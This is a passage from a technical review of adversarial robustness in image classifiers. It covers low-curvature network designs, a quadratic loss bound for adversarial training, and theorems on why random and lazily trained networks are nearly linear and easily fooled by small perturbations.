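The low-curvature network from Srinivas and colleagues limits curvature through the network's design. It is a more direct test of linearity because it leaves the slope almost unchanged. For a function of one variable made of two layers, f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), the ratio of second to first derivative is

f″/f′ = f₁″/f₁′ + (f₂″/f₂′) · f₁′

The network's total relative curvature is the sum of each layer's relative curvature multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. If three layers each have a relative curvature of 1 and a slope of 3, the total is 1 + 3 + 9 = 13. If their slopes are 1, the total is 3. Srinivas and colleagues proved a similar bound for networks with many inputs, so training can limit curvature everywhere by controlling each layer's curvature and slope.

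They replaced ReLU with an activation called centered softplus:

(1/β) · log((1 + e^(βx)) / 2)

For large β this activation function is close to ReLU, and as β approaches zero it becomes the straight line x/2. Each activation layer has its own learned β, and a penalty pushes these values down. The weights of the convolutional and fully connected layers are rescaled so that none of these layers can amplify a change in its input. Batch normalization layers can amplify changes, but only up to a learned limit that training also penalizes.

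When Srinivas and colleagues added small random noise to images, the relative change in the gradient was about ten times smaller in the low-curvature models than in ordinary ones. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 77.3% for the low-curvature network and 77.4% for the ordinary one. Each pass through the data took about 160 seconds, compared with about 100 for ordinary training and about 500 for CURE or adversarial training.

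More stable gradients made the network only slightly harder to fool. Under PGD with a Euclidean budget of 0.2, its accuracy was 17.7%, compared with 16.1% for the ordinary network. Srinivas and colleagues also tested an older method that combines softplus with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This method lowered normalised curvature about as much, from 271 to 70, while leaving the gradient's length at 18.1. Accuracy at the same budget was 16.2%.

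Low curvature helped more in a network that already had a small slope. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 0.8 points at a budget of 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2. This fits the table of steep and shallow lines, where a network with an accurate first-order prediction is robust only if the predicted change is small. The gain grew with the budget, which suggests that linearity could matter more at standard CIFAR budgets, which are larger. A perturbation of length 0.2, spread evenly, changes each pixel by less than one gray level.

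### Low-curvature activations in adversarial training

In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) trained on adversarial examples as usual and changed only the activation function. They define an activation's curvature as its largest second derivative. In a simple two-layer network, the input Hessian is proportional to the activations' second derivatives, so low-curvature activations should make the network's response less curved. In adversarially trained ResNet-18s, the largest Hessian eigenvalues were smaller with low-curvature activations.

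They trained each network for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD with a budget of 8 gray levels. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, with the smooth activations in order of decreasing curvature. ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so it appears separately at the end. The last column is for the version of each network that did best on held-out images during training.

| Activation | Training images, final | Test images, final | Test images, best version |
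|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| GELU | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| Mish | 57.0% | 49.2% | 49.6% |
| SiLU | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |
| ReLU | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |

Low-curvature activations greatly reduced the gap between training and test accuracy, but mainly by lowering accuracy on the training images. Final test accuracy was nearly the same for GELU, Mish, SiLU and ReLU, and stopping ReLU training early gave the best result. Singla and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a function that multiplies x by the sigmoid of βx. Increasing β from 0.5 to 10, which makes the function more sharply curved, raised final test accuracy under attack from 45.2% to 50.6%.

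On CIFAR-100, where the networks overfitted more severely, a low-curvature activation helped more. Final test accuracy under attack was 24.3% with SiLU and 18.8% with ReLU. But early stopping again removed the difference, with SiLU at 25.8% and ReLU at 25.9%. These results suggest that low curvature reduces overfitting during long adversarial training, but they don't show that it is an independent source of robustness. They also don't support a simple reading of the theory that Singla and colleagues borrow from the CURE paper, in which lower curvature by itself increases robustness. The theory predicts that increase only if the gradient and the lead stay the same.

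### Bounding the loss through the logits

Another recent penalty limits the effect of a perturbation without requiring the network to be linear. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, expand the loss as a function of the logits instead of the pixels. If d is the change in the logits that a perturbation causes, and q is the derivative of the loss with respect to the clean image's logits, then

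L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + q·d + ¼‖d‖²

The bound holds for any network because the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is at most ½ in any direction. During training, an existing attack generates δ, and the optimizer minimizes the right-hand side of the bound instead of the loss on the perturbed image.

The last term penalizes large changes in the logits, whether or not they are linear. If the two logits move by equal amounts in opposite directions in the linear model whose lead falls from 5 to −0.9, the bound is about 4.4, while the actual loss is 1.24. If they move a tenth as far from the same initial lead, the bound drops to about 0.05. A network with exactly linear logits can therefore have a high or low penalty, depending on how steep the logits are.

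You and Lee added the bound to several training methods for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 gray levels. The table compares the usual adversarial loss with the bound.

| Training attack or method | Clean, usual loss | Clean, bound | AutoAttack, usual loss | AutoAttack, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.5% | 80.2% | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| N-FGSM | 81.2% | 80.8% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
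| FGSM with GradAlign | 82.9% | 79.8% | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| ELLE-A | 82.1% | 77.6% | 43.5% | 45.5% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.3% | 71.1% | 43.3% | 38.5% |

The bound improved robustness even when training already included GradAlign or ELLE-A, both of which penalize nonlinearity. You and Lee attribute the gains to a flatter loss, and the largest Hessian eigenvalues were generally smaller with the bound. As with CURE, smaller logit changes could explain both the gains and the smaller eigenvalues. The bound usually reduced clean accuracy, so You and Lee also tested a version that gradually replaces it with the usual loss during training. With ELLE-A, this version recovered most of the lost clean accuracy, reaching 81.0%, and left accuracy under AutoAttack unchanged.

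Only FGSM with a random start became clearly less robust. You and Lee suggest that its training perturbations were often poor or misleading, so the bound smoothed the loss around the wrong points. The inequality limits the loss only at the perturbation that the training attack finds, so if the attack is weak, the loss can be higher at other perturbations within the budget.

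## What has been proved about near-linearity

Measurements show how linear particular networks are, but not why networks are close to linear. Since 2020, theorists have proved that random weights, like those a network has before training, are enough to make many networks nearly linear over the length of an adversarial perturbation. They have proved much less about trained networks.

### Why a random linear function is easy to fool

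A linear function w·x can classify an input x by the sign of its output. If x has d = 10,000 coordinates, each of size about 1, its length is about √10,000 = 100. If each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, w has length about 1. The output is then a sum of 10,000 terms of size about 0.01, which mostly cancel because their signs are random. For about 95% of random choices of w, the output lies between −2 and 2.

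Moving x by a distance of 2 along or against w changes the output by 2, enough to flip the label in those cases. The step is only 2% as long as x. For any large d, the distance to the boundary is usually around ‖x‖/√d.

The same argument works for a network if its output at x is not too large, its gradient there is not too small, and the gradient barely changes over the length of the step. The lemma from Bubeck and colleagues then implies that the output stays close to its first-order prediction, so the step flips the label.

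### Fully connected networks with random weights

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that gradient flow, a continuous path that follows the current gradient, usually flips the label within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d of the input x, up to logarithmic factors. Gradient descent with small enough steps does the same. In their proof, enough units stay active near x to keep the gradient from becoming small. The gradient could still change direction, so the proof doesn't show that the networks are nearly linear or that a single gradient step would flip the label.

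Bubeck and colleagues proved that random two-layer networks are nearly linear. With a smooth activation, each unit bends the output only along its own weight vector, and its random output sign makes it as likely to bend the output up as down, so most of the curvature cancels. Even in the most curved direction, the remaining curvature is only about 1/√d for d inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 inputs, the gradient would change by about 1% over a distance of 1.

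For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues instead bounded the effect of units that switch on or off. In a network with 10,000 inputs and a million hidden units, moving x a distance of 1 in a fixed direction perpendicular to x switches about 3,200 units, so the path crosses thousands of linear pieces. But those units are 0.3% of the total and their contributions have random signs, so the gradient changes by only about 8% of its length. They add that their ReLU proof also works for a step in the same direction for every input, which would make the perturbation universal.

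*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to deeper networks. The proof splits the change in the gradient into one term per layer, for the units that switch in that layer, and shows that every term is small. The perturbation the theorem allows is still proportional to ‖x‖/√d, but the constant grows exponentially with the number of layers.

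*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limits on width. It proved near-linearity around x only along the gradient, which is enough for a one-step attack.

The table gives the conditions of each theorem. "Fixed" depth means that the number of layers does not change as the number of inputs, d, grows.

| Theorem | Depth | Activation | Width | One step proved to suffice |
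|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fixed | ReLU | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the previous one | No |
| Bubeck and colleagues, smooth case | Two layers | Smooth | Less than exponential in d | Yes |
| Bubeck and colleagues, ReLU case | Two layers | ReLU | From about d log² d to about exp(d^0.24) | Yes |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed | ReLU | Narrowest layer wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest | Yes |
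| Montanari and Wu | Fixed | Almost any continuous function | Any width that grows with d | Yes |

These conditions describe what happens as d grows, and they can be hard to meet at realistic sizes. The two-layer ReLU theorem leaves its constants unspecified. If they were all 1, no network width would meet the theorem's conditions for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, because the network would need at least 21 million hidden units and at most about 40,000. This is true even if the step is allowed to fail more than a third of the time.

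Experiments suggest the effect appears in much smaller networks. Bubeck and colleagues tested random two-layer networks and found that, with more than about 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, some step along the gradient flipped the label in every trial. The average step needed was about the same size in all the networks, so the perturbation became smaller relative to the input as the input dimension d grew. They saw similar results with up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks needed more inputs and units to reach a 100% success rate.

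Bartlett and colleagues proved that sufficiently wide random ReLU networks with at least d³ layers, where d is the input dimension, are usually almost constant over all input vectors of a given length, and so have no adversarial examples. For d = 10,000, that means at least a trillion layers. Montanari and Wu suggest that a deep random network that gives both labels to a substantial share of inputs would still have adversarial examples, but its output would be rougher, so one gradient step would be less likely to find them.

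### Convolutional networks with random weights

A network can be provably vulnerable to adversarial examples without being nearly linear. If each label covers a substantial share of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point on the sphere is close to a point with the other label. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, applied a version of this fact to random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth and any width. For odd activations such as tanh, only the first layer has to be random, and the later layers can have any depth and any weights that don't depend on the first layer.

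The proof that adversarial examples exist does not use near-linearity and gives no way to find them, so it provides little support for the 2014 hypothesis. A proof that the gradient stays nearly constant supports the hypothesis more strongly.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step flips the label of a random convolutional network with probability at least 95%. For typical inputs, the step's length is proportional to ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the shortest possible even for a random linear function. The main difficulty was bounding how much a convolutional layer can stretch its input. They did this by splitting the input into spatial frequencies, which the layer transforms separately.

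Their theorem requires a fixed depth and an activation with a continuous second derivative, which excludes ReLU, though they conjecture that a similar proof would work for it. The number of channels (values per position) can't grow too much from one layer to the next, and in every layer, including the input, it must be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions. A colour photograph has three channels at any resolution, so the theorem does not cover ordinary image classifiers as images get larger.

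### Networks whose weights barely move

Very wide networks can fit their training data while each unit's weights stay close to their starting values, which theorists call lazy training. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) considered two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden units, where no unit's weight vector moves farther than a constant divided by √m. For a given input, training can then change the on-off state of at most a constant times √m units, which is on the order of a thousand in a network with a million units.

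The trained network is therefore still similar enough to the random one for the same argument to work. Wang and colleagues proved that one gradient step of length proportional to ‖x‖/√d usually flips the label. With high probability, this holds at once for all networks whose weights are within the allowed distance of their starting values, so no training method, including adversarial training, can make such a network robust.

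For inputs of dimension d, the theorem requires a width of at least d^2.4 (about 8.8 million units for an MNIST digit) and at most about exp(d^0.24). Wang and colleagues tested much narrower networks, with 1,000 to 100,000 units, trained to tell 0s from 1s. They stopped training before the weights moved too far, and all the networks had test errors below 1%. As the image size increased from 25 to 784 pixels, the smallest one-step perturbation that flipped the label shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√d, as predicted.

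With adversarial training and perturbations 20% as long as the image, accuracy under PGD fell to zero when the weights had to stay close to their starting values. Networks could become completely robust to the attack once the limit on movement exceeded about 25/√m. For m = 1,000 units and 784 pixels, this limit is 0.79, less than 3% of the initial length of a unit's weight vector. Telling 0s from 1s is an easy task, but the result suggests the theorem may stop applying after quite modest training.

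More movement also made the networks trained without adversarial examples more robust. Flipping the label took a larger perturbation, even though the gradient became longer. A longer gradient means a steeper slope, so the added robustness must have come from a larger lead for the predicted class, a less linear response, or both.

### Training data that leave some directions unused

Melamed and colleagues proved a result that holds however far training moves the weights. It applies when the training data lie in a linear subspace, which leaves some input directions unused. In MNIST, for instance, some pixels near the corners are black in every training image. Their value is always zero, so gradient descent leaves the first-layer weights attached to them at their random starting values.

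The same is true of any direction perpendicular to all the training data. Each update to a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it has no component in that direction. The part of the weights that responds to unused directions stays random, and an argument like the one for random two-layer networks applies to it. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The network has two layers and a single output. Gradient descent trains only the first layer, while the second keeps its random signs.
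- The activation is smooth, and its slope never falls below some positive constant. A smoothed leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, qualifies, but an ordinary ReLU does not.
- The number of unused dimensions is at least a fixed fraction of d.
- The number of hidden units is at least proportional to the number of unused dimensions.

Under these conditions, moving from a point in the data subspace along an unused direction barely changes the gradient's component in the unused directions, as long as the distance is much shorter than √d. The theorem doesn't cover movement within the data subspace, where training does change the weights. Melamed and colleagues explain that they impose conditions on the activation because they assume so little about the data. Without a minimum slope, for example, training could leave every unit on a flat part of its activation, and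 the gradient could vanish.

The explicit bound is weak at moderate sizes. Suppose the activation's slope lies between 0.5 and 1 and changes at a rate of at most 1, the network has 10,000 hidden units, and each of the theorem's two bounds has a 1% chance of failing. With 10,000 unused dimensions, the theorem allows the gradient's component to change by up to 0.75 over a distance of 1, but guarantees it a length of about 0.49. With about 150,000 unused dimensions, the largest allowed change falls to 0.20, about 40% of the guaranteed length. The actual change could be much smaller in both cases.

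The theorem requires directions along which the training images do not vary at all, and natural photographs may have none. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 input dimensions, so the images almost certainly span the whole space. The images vary very little along many directions, and training might change the weights less along these, but the theorem does not cover them. Weight decay, which is common in training, would also shrink the random component that the proof relies on.

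### How far the proofs reach

The distance in these theorems, ‖x‖/√d, is similar to the distances at which trained networks fail. If pixel values typically differ from their average by 60 gray levels, and the network subtracts that average first, ‖x‖/√d for an ImageNet photograph is about 0.15 gray levels per pixel value. DeepFool's median first step in trained ImageNet classifiers was 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels. Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, and gradient descent found adversarial examples within a few times ‖x‖/√d for most of 1,000 images.

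This agreement is only modest evidence that the proofs explain why trained networks fail. The theorems do not determine constant factors, and training changes both the slope and the lead. The distance to an adversarial example could match the theory even if the network's response is far from linear.

Unlike the networks in the proofs, the classifiers that researchers have measured have dozens of layers, all trained, and components such as attention, normalization and skip connections. More importantly, the proofs for random networks rely on the units' bends having independent random signs. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the same errors on the same data, so the bends can reinforce one another instead of cancelling.

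Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks that start with random weights stay nearly linear as they train. The features of ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S/16 appear not to, since Szymkowiak and colleagues found that training cut their departure scales from several gray levels to a fraction of one.
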